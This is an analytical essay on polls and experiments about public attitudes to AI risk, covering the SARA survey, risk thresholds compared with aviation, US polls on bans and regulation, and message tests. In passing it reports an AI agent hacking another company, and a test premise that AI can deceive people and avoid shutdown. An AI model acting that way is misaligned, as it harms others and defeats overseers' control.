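Researchers at the University of Queensland surveyed 933 Australians for the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) 2025, and 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The psychologist Michael Noetel described the results in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026).

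The researchers also asked about trade-offs. About 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a delay of 50 years. About half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and 20 more years of life.

Most participants wanted the government to regulate AI more strictly. Asked to choose, 74% worried more that it would regulate too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. Seventy-two percent put managing risks ahead of driving innovation, and 83% thought regulation was already behind the technology. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. About nine in ten said that safeguards such as mandatory testing, independent audits and incident reporting would increase their trust. The Lowy Institute's *Artificial intelligence majority say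 risks outweigh benefits* similarly reports that 64% of Australians think AI's risks outweigh its benefits, up 12 points from 2024.

A risk threshold is harder to derive from these answers. If 94% of participants wanted AI to be as safe as aviation and only about half refused a 1% risk of catastrophe, at least about 44% wanted aviation's level of safety but did not refuse a risk that is enormous by aviation standards. They may have thought that ending climate change and living 20 years longer justified an exception, which would make their answers consistent. Or they may have taken "as safe as aviation" to mean "very safe", without any number in mind.

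The refusals are also difficult to interpret. A person who expects to live another 40 years and takes a 1% risk of dying now loses 0.4 years on average, while the promised gain is 20 years. On a purely selfish calculation, almost everyone should accept. Refusing can still be reasonable, because a catastrophe would also kill other people who had no say, and might leave no future generations. Some participants may not have believed in the benefits. But a person who can't tell a 1% risk from a 10% risk would give the same answer as someone who had thought about all of this.

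The questions about delay give slightly better evidence that people were weighing the drawbacks, because support was lower for a 50-year delay than for a ten-year one. They don't show whether people responded to the probabilities. A survey could test this by offering some participants a cut in risk from 5% to 0.5% and others a cut from 0.05% to 0.005%, which prevents a hundredth as much harm. If support were the same in both groups, the 80% would mean that people want AI to be safer, but not that they would wait ten years for this reduction. Support might also fall if the question described what people would lose by waiting, such as new medicines.

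### How AI became "4,000 times" riskier than flying

Noetel argued that AI falls far short of what the public wants because, according to expert forecasts, it is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying. Commercial aviation kills about 150 people a year, so a risk 4,000 times as high would mean 600,000 deaths a year. Noetel also compared the risk to five Dreamliner airliners crashing every day, or 1,825 a year. Dividing 600,000 deaths by 1,825 crashes gives about 330 per crash, roughly a full aircraft. The two comparisons agree, so the figure of 4,000 appears to be a ratio of expected deaths per year (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability).

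The forecasts Noetel cited put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. The article does not state how many people the catastrophe would kill, but one can work backwards. Over 75 years, 600,000 deaths a year add up to 45 million. If the chance of catastrophe is 2%, the calculation is:

45 million ÷ 0.02 = 2.25 billion

Noetel gave a higher ratio of 30,000 for the views of AI experts. With a 12% chance of catastrophe, that implies about 2.8 billion deaths. Both ratios therefore seem to be based on a catastrophe that kills a quarter to a third of humanity on average.

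Yearly deaths allow AI and flying to be compared over the same period. The chance of dying on a flight is about 1 in 30 million. Dividing the 2% figure for AI by that number would make AI look 600,000 times riskier, but the 2% covers most of a century, not a single flight. Yearly totals don't show how the risk is distributed, however. Spread over about 8.2 billion people, 600,000 deaths a year give each person a yearly risk of about 1 in 14,000. This is roughly 2,200 times the risk from flying for someone who flies once a year, but only 22 times the risk for someone who flies 100 times a year. People who never fly would bear the same risk from AI as everyone else.

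Whether these risks count as acceptable also depends on the industry used for comparison. A yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 to each person would fall just inside the middle band of the British nuclear limits, where regulators tolerate a risk under conditions. The AI experts' forecast gives about 1 in 1,800, which those regulators would consider unacceptable. Limits for accidents that kill many people at once are much stricter. Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for transporting dangerous substances under which a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable for an accident that kills 1,000 people, let alone two billion. A 2% chance over 75 years is higher than that, at about 1 in 3,750 a year.

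A more basic problem is that the aviation figure comes from counting deaths, while the AI figure comes from opinions about something that has never happened. Noetel reported that estimates from AI researchers and company chief executives range from 2% to 25%. The definition of a catastrophe matters just as much. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, of which Noetel is the corresponding author, a catastrophe could mean as few as a million deaths. At that size, the experts' 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities by 2030 would mean an expected toll of 43,000 a year, or about 290 times that of aviation. That ratio is much smaller than Noetel's, even though the probability is ten times higher.

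The ratio of 4,000 is therefore too unreliable to use as a measurement, but it helps show how low the risk would need to be. For AI to be only as deadly as flying, the chance of the same catastrophe by 2100 would have to be 1 in 200,000, which is 4,000 times lower than the forecast of 2%. Even if that forecast were 100 times too high, AI would still miss the standard that 94% of the participants wanted. Sceptics can fairly say that nobody knows the real probability, but that uncertainty also prevents them from claiming that it is below 1 in 200,000.

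A better argument is that AI's larger benefits can justify a less strict limit. Regulators often copy limits from other industries, but Koessler and colleagues noted that this may not work for AI because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases could reasonably accept more risk from it than from an airline.

### Who should choose the number

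Koessler and colleagues argued that regulators are the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds, and that companies should experiment with them in the meantime. They noted that companies already make this choice implicitly whenever they release a model. Making regulators responsible would still leave the threshold open, because regulators disagree widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the British limit for transporting dangerous substances is a yearly chance of 1 in a million. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

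The Seoul commitments let companies set the limit, which know their models best and can revise a framework faster than a legislature can revise a law. Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, takes a position that would largely have the same effect for catastrophic risks, though it has not argued that companies should set the limit. It wants AI-specific regulation to be a "last resort" because badly designed rules could slow innovation, and would rather rely on existing privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination law. Noetel replied that consumer laws do not cover the particular risks of autonomous systems that pursue goals, and that people will not adopt a technology whose makers they distrust. The second argument is weaker, because more than a billion people already use AI.

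In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) argued for involving the public in weighing AI's risks against its benefits, because anyone who does so brings their own values and interests, and European law leaves most of this weighing to companies without requiring them to consult citizens. They asked a representative sample of 488 Germans about using AI to give legal advice and to settle disputes in place of a judge. The participants named a wide variety of risks and benefits, and many weighed them against each other in some detail, such as cheaper access to justice against biased decisions.

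This is good evidence that ordinary people can help decide which harms and benefits should count, but weaker evidence that they can choose a risk threshold, because a legal dispute is much easier to imagine than the difference between a risk of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. A regulator could make choosing a threshold easier by asking people to compare AI with several familiar hazards, converting their answers into a proposed limit and publishing it for comment, as the American nuclear regulator did with its safety goals. If the same people demanded that AI be as safe as flying in one answer and accepted a 1% risk of catastrophe in another, the regulator could point out the conflict and ask again.

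## What polls show about slowing, banning and regulating AI

Pollsters ask people whether AI is developing too fast, how much it worries them and which of a few policies they would choose. They seldom ask what chance of disaster people would accept. Large majorities of Americans want more caution than they think they are getting. Their preferred policy is harder to establish, because a ban can win a majority or lose badly within a single poll, depending on the alternative offered.

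### Speed, fear and trust

Americans' opinion of the speed of AI development hardly changed between February and September 2026. In February, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). The "too quickly" share was 65% around the end of May (YouGov, 2026). By late September, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents had hacked another company, and leaders of AI companies had begun to call for a slowdown, but the share was still 64% in an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

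Few people who answered "too fast" seem to have been guessing. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did, while 99% of AP-NORC's sample answered too fast, too slow or about right. If many of the "too fast" answers were guesses, Pew's figure should have been clearly lower than AP-NORC's. It was not, and Pew instead found fewer people who thought the pace was about right or too slow.

*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* found that just under half of Americans in 2023 thought AI was developing too fast. A differently worded poll that year for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stricter rules, found that 72% wanted to slow AI down. This 23-point gap is larger than the apparent rise since 2023, so the rise may be smaller or larger than it looks.

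Trends are more reliable when one pollster repeats a question. In April 2025, 44% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that this share had risen to 55% by March 2026, and it was 53% in September. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI also rose, from 69% to 74% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Where the timing is clear from these polls, most of the rise in concern came before the spring of 2026.

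Many people worry that AI could threaten human survival, but fewer believe that superintelligence would kill everyone. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll report released on September 30, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Four months earlier, YouGov had asked people whether they agreed that a superintelligence would kill all of humanity no matter who built it, a claim adapted from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Only 22% agreed, and 50% disagreed.

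Both results can be true, since people guard against disasters they do not expect, as when they insure their houses against fire. YouGov's question cannot support its conclusion that most Americans do not see AI as an existential threat, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten should also disagree that everyone will die. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

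Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 45% had no trust in them at all and another 29% did not have much. Approval of President Trump's handling of AI was also low, at 31% in an AP-NORC poll.

Australians seem to have similar worries, but the two countries' surveys are hard to compare. In the SARA survey, 74% of Australians were more worried about too little regulation than too much. In June and July 2026, 68% of Americans said their government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said too much, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another 22% said the amount was about right, an option the Australian survey did not offer. If those Americans had had to choose between too little and too much, the American figure could have been anywhere from 68% to 90%. Both countries are rich, English-speaking democracies, so their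 similarity is weak evidence about opinion in China or India.

### How the alternatives make the majority

Partisan views on AI appear less firm when a poll lets respondents say they trust neither party. In April 2026, Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters which party would handle AI better, and 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. In September, AP-NORC gave respondents the option of trusting neither party, and 39% chose it, while 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

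In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% of respondents wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted speed, even if that led to mistakes. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reported that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development that would keep the country ahead of rivals such as China. Neither question had a middle answer for people content with the current pace. The Axios wording also implied that going slowly would produce a good result, which is what the two sides dispute.

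The most quoted figure on superintelligence comes from a survey of 2,000 adults that the consulting firm Bryson Gillette ran between September 29 and October 5, 2025. The Future of Life Institute published the survey while it was gathering signatures for a ban. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) includes the description that respondents read first, which defined superhuman AI as far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks and mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". According to the description, many researchers thought such AI could follow within months or weeks of AI that equals human experts.

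Afterwards, 64% were "not bought in" to developing superhuman AI under current conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits this figure into the 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and the 34% who thought developers should go ahead only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) attaches the 64% to the conditional position and then adds "or should never be developed at all", as if those who said "never" were not already counted in the 64%. A majority did reject building superhuman AI without proof of safety, but less than a third supported a permanent ban, such as the one in the Sanders and Casar bill.

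People were more relaxed about "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled humans across many tasks. Only 17% said "never" to it, and 40% wanted proof of safety first.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters who chose between policies two at a time. Voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

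In this poll, 63% of voters chose a ban on more powerful AI over no regulation, but only 21% preferred the ban to standards. At least 42% of the sample, two-thirds of the ban's apparent supporters, therefore chose the ban without preferring it to standards. Most of them would rather have had standards, which the first question did not offer. A report that 63% of voters chose a ban would be true but would leave this out.

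The institute found a similar effect with data centres. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% of respondents preferred a ban. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards.

When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had reported the same overall result twelve days earlier, that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, but that question did not offer slowing down as an alternative, so people who would prefer a slowdown could still support the pause.

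| Poll | What a halt competed with | Share for the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Nothing (support or oppose) | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No regulation | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slowing down and two other options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory standards | 21% |

The halts in the table differ in detail, but roughly a fifth to a third of Americans want one as their first choice. Another group, about as large or larger, would accept a halt if they thought the alternative was to do nothing.

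More people also want light rules than the 8% who chose no regulation. The institute described that option as leaving all responsibility with users, which few supporters of light regulation propose. When asked to choose between required and voluntary review of AI systems, 22% chose voluntary review. In August 2026, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation, while 59% preferred strict regulation because of AI's risks. A quarter of the public is a fairer estimate of support for lighter rules, though still a clear minority.

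### Sponsors, agreement and unsettled minds

The two polls with the most detail on bans both come from organisations that want stricter rules, and this shows in some of the wording. The AI Policy Institute's poll said its standards were meant to prevent AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, so voters could support that goal without considering whether the standards would achieve it. The institute's summary calls the competing policy an "outright" ban in one place and a "temporary" one in another, and these might appeal to different people.

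The Future of Life Institute overstated its poll results even more. Its president, Max Tegmark, said in an institute statement that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", based on the finding that only 5% of respondents wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. But that 95% includes about 11% who wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes, 16% whom the pollsters classed as ambiguous, and a few who were unsure.

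Bryson Gillette also reported that people who know more about AI are more cautious. Among people who scored high on a 16-question test about AI's current abilities, 72% were "not bought in" to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. But the correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and take steps to avoid being shut down, so the test partly measured whether people already believed AI was dangerous. Those who did were naturally more cautious. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more willing to let companies decide.

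However, sponsorship does not explain the support for standards. Quinnipiac, a university pollster, asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 86% said yes and 9% said no. Support was higher than in the AI Policy Institute's poll, even though Quinnipiac's question mentioned a drawback. Rutgers' 59% is the lowest of the three, probably because "strictly regulated" is stronger than "standards" and the alternative answer included innovation.

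People's tendency to agree with whatever a pollster reads out may also distort the results. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64% picked much the same limit or a stricter one from a list. Part of the 18-point gap may come from the eight months between the polls, or from one surveying voters and the other all adults. The rest is roughly what one would expect if some people agree with any reasonable-sounding statement.

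Bryson Gillette's results contain a clearer sign of this. Heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among people who work in AI or machine learning, yet 52% of them supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both. YouGov's respondents, however, did not agree with everything. Majorities endorsed comments by the heads of Google and OpenAI and by Pope Leo XIV, but only 22% endorsed Yudkowsky's.

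Many people may also have no settled opinion for a poll to measure. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice in 2026, about four months apart, and measured how closely their answers matched. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same positions relative to one another, and 0 that their earlier answers did not help predict their later ones. The correlation was 0.64 for what they expected AI to do to the country and 0.55 for their views on local data centres.

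These correlations are low enough to show that many people changed their answers. But the correlation for how often people said they used AI was only 0.66. Opinions about AI's effects were almost as stable as these reports of behaviour, so some of the movement probably comes from careless answers and changing circumstances. Annenberg published no correlation for opinions on regulation. The overall share who wanted more regulation rose from 65% to 68%, a change small enough to be chance.

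People seem least certain about which institutions should regulate AI. When Annenberg asked in February and March whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 33% were not sure. If the poll had not accepted that answer, support for both would have been higher.

The margins of error that pollsters publish are small compared with these effects, though they can be too low. Pollsters weight their samples, counting some people's answers more heavily to match the population, which makes the results less precise. Annenberg calculated that weighting left its 1,320 interviews about as informative as 790 from a simple random sample. Bryson Gillette also weighted its sample, but its stated margin of 2.2 points is what 2,000 unweighted interviews would give. Annenberg's correction would raise it to 2.8 points. By contrast, changing the alternative moved support for the AI Policy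 Institute's ban by 42 points.

### Where the polls really disagree

Differences in wording can explain most of the apparent contradictions between polls, but not the ones about age. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of voters aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. YouGov also found older adults more pessimistic about AI. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that voters over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to think AI is moving too fast.

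Annenberg found the opposite, with 47% of adults under 30 expecting AI to harm the country over the next ten years, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. Younger respondents were also more concerned in AP-NORC's poll, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

Young people who vote may be more comfortable with AI than those who don't, which could explain the results from the AI Policy Institute and Fox News, but not YouGov's, since YouGov surveyed all adults. I expect AP-NORC and Annenberg to be more accurate about young adults in general, because they recruit at random, while YouGov uses a panel that anyone can join and get paid for answering.

 

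The gap between the parties on speed also varies between polls. In YouGov's survey at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. In AP-NORC's September survey, the figures were 76% and 54%, a gap of 22 points. The two organisations recruit people differently and may sort them into parties differently, which could partly explain why the second gap is larger.

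Republicans may also have changed their minds. Trump spent September resisting calls for a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, and many people take their view of an unfamiliar issue from a leader or party they trust. Annenberg's figures fit this timing, since they show no sign of Republicans turning against regulation before the autumn. The share of Republicans who thought the government had done too little rose from 53% in early spring to 58% in early summer. Only another survey by the same pollster could show whether Republican opinion turned after that.

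Party positions on AI have shifted recently. In late 2024, Rutgers found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By mid-2026, Republicans were the more hopeful party in YouGov's survey. Among them, 46% expected AI to affect them personally for the better and 28% for the worse, while more Democrats expected harm than benefit.

### How much voters care

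Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm that works with Democrats, ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues by importance to voters in early 2026, although AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. That rise matters to politicians, but an issue ranked this low may still decide few elections.

It is unclear how much further AI had risen among the public's priorities by the autumn. In September, about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority in the government's approach to AI, but AP-NORC did not ask them to weigh AI against prices, health care or immigration. Attention had not grown in the first half of the year. In Annenberg's surveys, 78% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI in early spring and 76% had by early summer.

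Opposition to data centres is the best evidence that AI was becoming an election issue. The share of people who opposed new ones in their area rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's two surveys, and the share who strongly opposed them rose from 31% to 44%. Fortune reported that data centres had become prominent in major races before the November midterm elections. But people can object to a data centre's electricity use, noise or effect on the landscape without thinking about superintelligence, so a candidate who wins votes by opposing one does not necessarily have a mandate to restrict AI models.

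Voters also have little reason to choose a party because of AI if they see no difference between the parties. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% thought she would have done about the same, a larger share than for any other policy in the survey.

### Limits that both parties accept

A public consensus needs support in both main parties, and the results below show how much that support varies by question.

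| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI needs a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow, September 2026 |
| Opposed to new data centres nearby | 69% | 54% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 |
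| In favour of export controls on AI software and hardware | 61% | 72% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |

The evidence of consensus is strongest for human control of AI. Agreement with the off switch is probably somewhat inflated because people could only agree or disagree, but the effect would have to be enormous to hide a Republican majority against it. AP-NORC also found that similar shares of both parties prioritize human control. The evidence for mandatory safety standards is nearly as strong. The AI Policy Institute reports gaps of only two to six points between the parties on its main safety questions, and more people chose the standards than a popular alternative.

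Republicans are much less united on how fast AI should develop. In AP-NORC's poll, a bare majority of them, 54%, said it was developing too fast, and the margin of error for Republicans alone is wider than the 2.9 points for the full sample. A modest majority of Republicans, 58%, wanted more regulation. Few people in either party wanted less, with only 9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats telling Annenberg that the government had done too much. Most of the remaining Republicans were content with the current level.

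Republicans and Democrats disagree more about the reasons for a policy than about the policy itself. Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats put more on limiting environmental harm. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, Democrats also favored international coordination more strongly, and Republicans responded more to arguments about security. These differences wouldn't necessarily prevent agreement on testing AI models, but they would make it hard to agree on a treaty that held the United States to the same limits as China.

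Neither a permanent ban on superintelligence nor an immediate stop to AI development can have majority support in both parties, because each is backed by 30% of the whole public. A conditional ban has more support. In Bryson Gillette's survey, the 64% who rejected superhuman AI under current conditions included people who would lift the ban once developers had shown that they could control the technology, and the 82% in the AI Policy Institute's poll agreed with a similar condition. Those who wanted development to continue leaned Republican but made up only 16% of adults.

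Neither of the two American proposals of September 2026 closely matches what most people prefer. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently, which is stricter than the condition most people support. The White House accord relies on companies to enforce their own promises, but voters preferred required to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led to company-led standards by 62% to 24%.

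Americans can support government rules on AI without trusting the government to write them. Fox News found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, though 57% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were confident in that ability. Bryson Gillette's respondents most often wanted international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. National regulators were close behind, and the companies building it came fourth. Americans of both parties largely agree that someone should have to show that such a system is safe, but they don't agree on whose judgment to accept.

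## What experiments show about messages on AI danger

Polls record opinions but cannot show what formed them, so researchers have given people warnings about AI to see whether their answers change. A single text can make people more worried, but there is much less evidence that it changes which rules they want or leads them to act.

### How a message test works

In a randomised message test, researchers randomly assign some participants to read a message and others, the control group, to read something unrelated or nothing. Everyone then answers the same questions. If the groups are large, they will be similar in age, politics and earlier worries about AI. So if their average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the researchers can conclude that the message caused the difference.

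In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. Most of them read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an invented politician about what AI and automation would do to the economy. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

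About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining difference between the groups. A sample of that size could miss a small effect, and in the meantime Donald Trump had been elected and the German government had fallen. But a campaign for a law needs changes in opinion that last through such events.

Each participant in the experiment read one statement and had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Real audiences also hear from the other side, and they give most political messages far less attention. The balanced statement came closest to a real debate because it gave reasons for both hope and worry. It raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points, about three-fifths of the increase from the pessimistic statement.

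The gap between what participants said and what they did was even larger. Almost 43% said they would sign a petition on Change.org, but only about 3% did. Some of those who didn't follow through may have been tired, because the link came at the end of the survey. The pessimistic statement had made more people want intervention, but it had no detectable effect on their willingness to sign.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

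The longest-running dispute over messages on AI danger is whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from more immediate harms. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*, and a House of Lords committee warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers. If they are right, headlines about extinction make people less concerned about biased software or lost jobs.

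Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. A control group saw no headlines. Every other participant saw five with short introductions, all about extinction, all about AI's present harms or all about its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic.

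As intended, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. They did not lower ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms, and in the first experiment they raised those ratings by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

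One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if headlines had no effect. The result narrowly missed significance after a correction for this. The third experiment, which was larger and measured each opinion with more questions, found a rise of 0.11, which could easily be chance. Based on a calculation from the published figures, the true effect there was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely.

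The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* went too far in taking this as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. People filling in rating scales can rate both dangers highly without having to choose between them, but parliaments have limited time and research funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes this distinction and notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Hanna and Bender could therefore still be right about governments even if they are wrong about readers.

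*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that both ways of describing the danger neglect harms in poorer countries, such as the disinformation campaigns Kenya has already experienced. Neither camp has answered this criticism, and none of the experiments described here recruited participants in poorer countries.

### What frightening texts change

Messages about human extinction from AI may change some opinions more easily than others. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna, describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Everyone except the control group read an article explaining how AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One version focused on the danger, another on promising efforts to reduce it, and a third moved from fear to hope.

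The fearful version raised readers' sense of the risk most, with 9% calling the existential risk extremely high, against 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. But all three versions increased support for a federal AI regulator, with no significant difference between them. The hopeful one did at least as well as the others, partly because its readers had more faith that regulation would work. Campaigners for a halt would therefore choose the fearful message, though it might not be needed to win support for a regulator. These conclusions are tentative, since Johanna used only one article for each tone and admits testing too many things without firm hypotheses.

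*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that human-like wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions on nearly everything it measured, including the danger of losing control of AI. Many critics suspect that the trouble lies in such wording, which describes AI models as if they were people who think and decide. The researchers gave Americans seven or eight pages of neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. Half read a version with human-like wording, such as a sentence about how models "think and make the decisions they do". In the version for the other half, that sentence referred to the "mechanisms behind them" instead.

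To check that a text could change opinions in one sitting, the researchers gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of articles on catastrophic risks. Of the 815 people in the final sample, 97 read it. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor for the effect on society was about 147,000, meaning the answers were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they had not. This is very strong evidence of a shift, but it does not measure how large the shift was.

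The result for safety testing is less certain than it looks, because Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with their own answers before reading, and the questions about testing were different each time. If the later questions tended to draw more pessimistic answers, confidence would have appeared to fall whatever people had read. The question about society was the same both times. The evidence was inconclusive on loss of control, a danger that worries many of the people who write such articles.

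The lack of a control group is a bigger problem in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered a survey both before and after the event.

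The 89 participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Their average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because people could only choose among seven ranges and the median crossed from one range into the next. Of the participants, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

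The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Some may also have given higher answers afterwards because they had just listened to Soares, who co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of this. Their most useful result is the difference within the audience. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and none of them lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. This would make sense if arguments persuade people mainly the first time they hear them, though groups of 15 and 10 provide only weak evidence.

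### Extinction or everyday harm

Soares leads with extinction because it is the danger he wants people to act on. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) share the fear but think leading with extinction is a poor way to build a movement. They would talk about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. They work in campaigning and policy advocacy at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they say they aim to mobilise the public.

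The researchers offer three psychological reasons: people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate the speed of exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They concede that they inferred these reasons from other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI.

In October 2025, researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed closely by those about children. Messages about extinction ranked last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups.

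This method ranks messages against each other without a control group, so the top message could persuade no one and the bottom one could still work well. Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one could drag down the theme's score. That happened to mental health, where a line about an AI therapist did very badly. Even without that line, the theme scored only about average, so the test gives little support to the advice to campaign on mental health.

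Other studies give reasons to doubt that warnings about job losses get people to act. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told Americans that experts expected AI to replace many workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the 2,440 participants became more concerned about unemployment on average, but their views on a basic income, job retraining and limits on automation did not change. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry about losing jobs, perhaps because people found it more believable.

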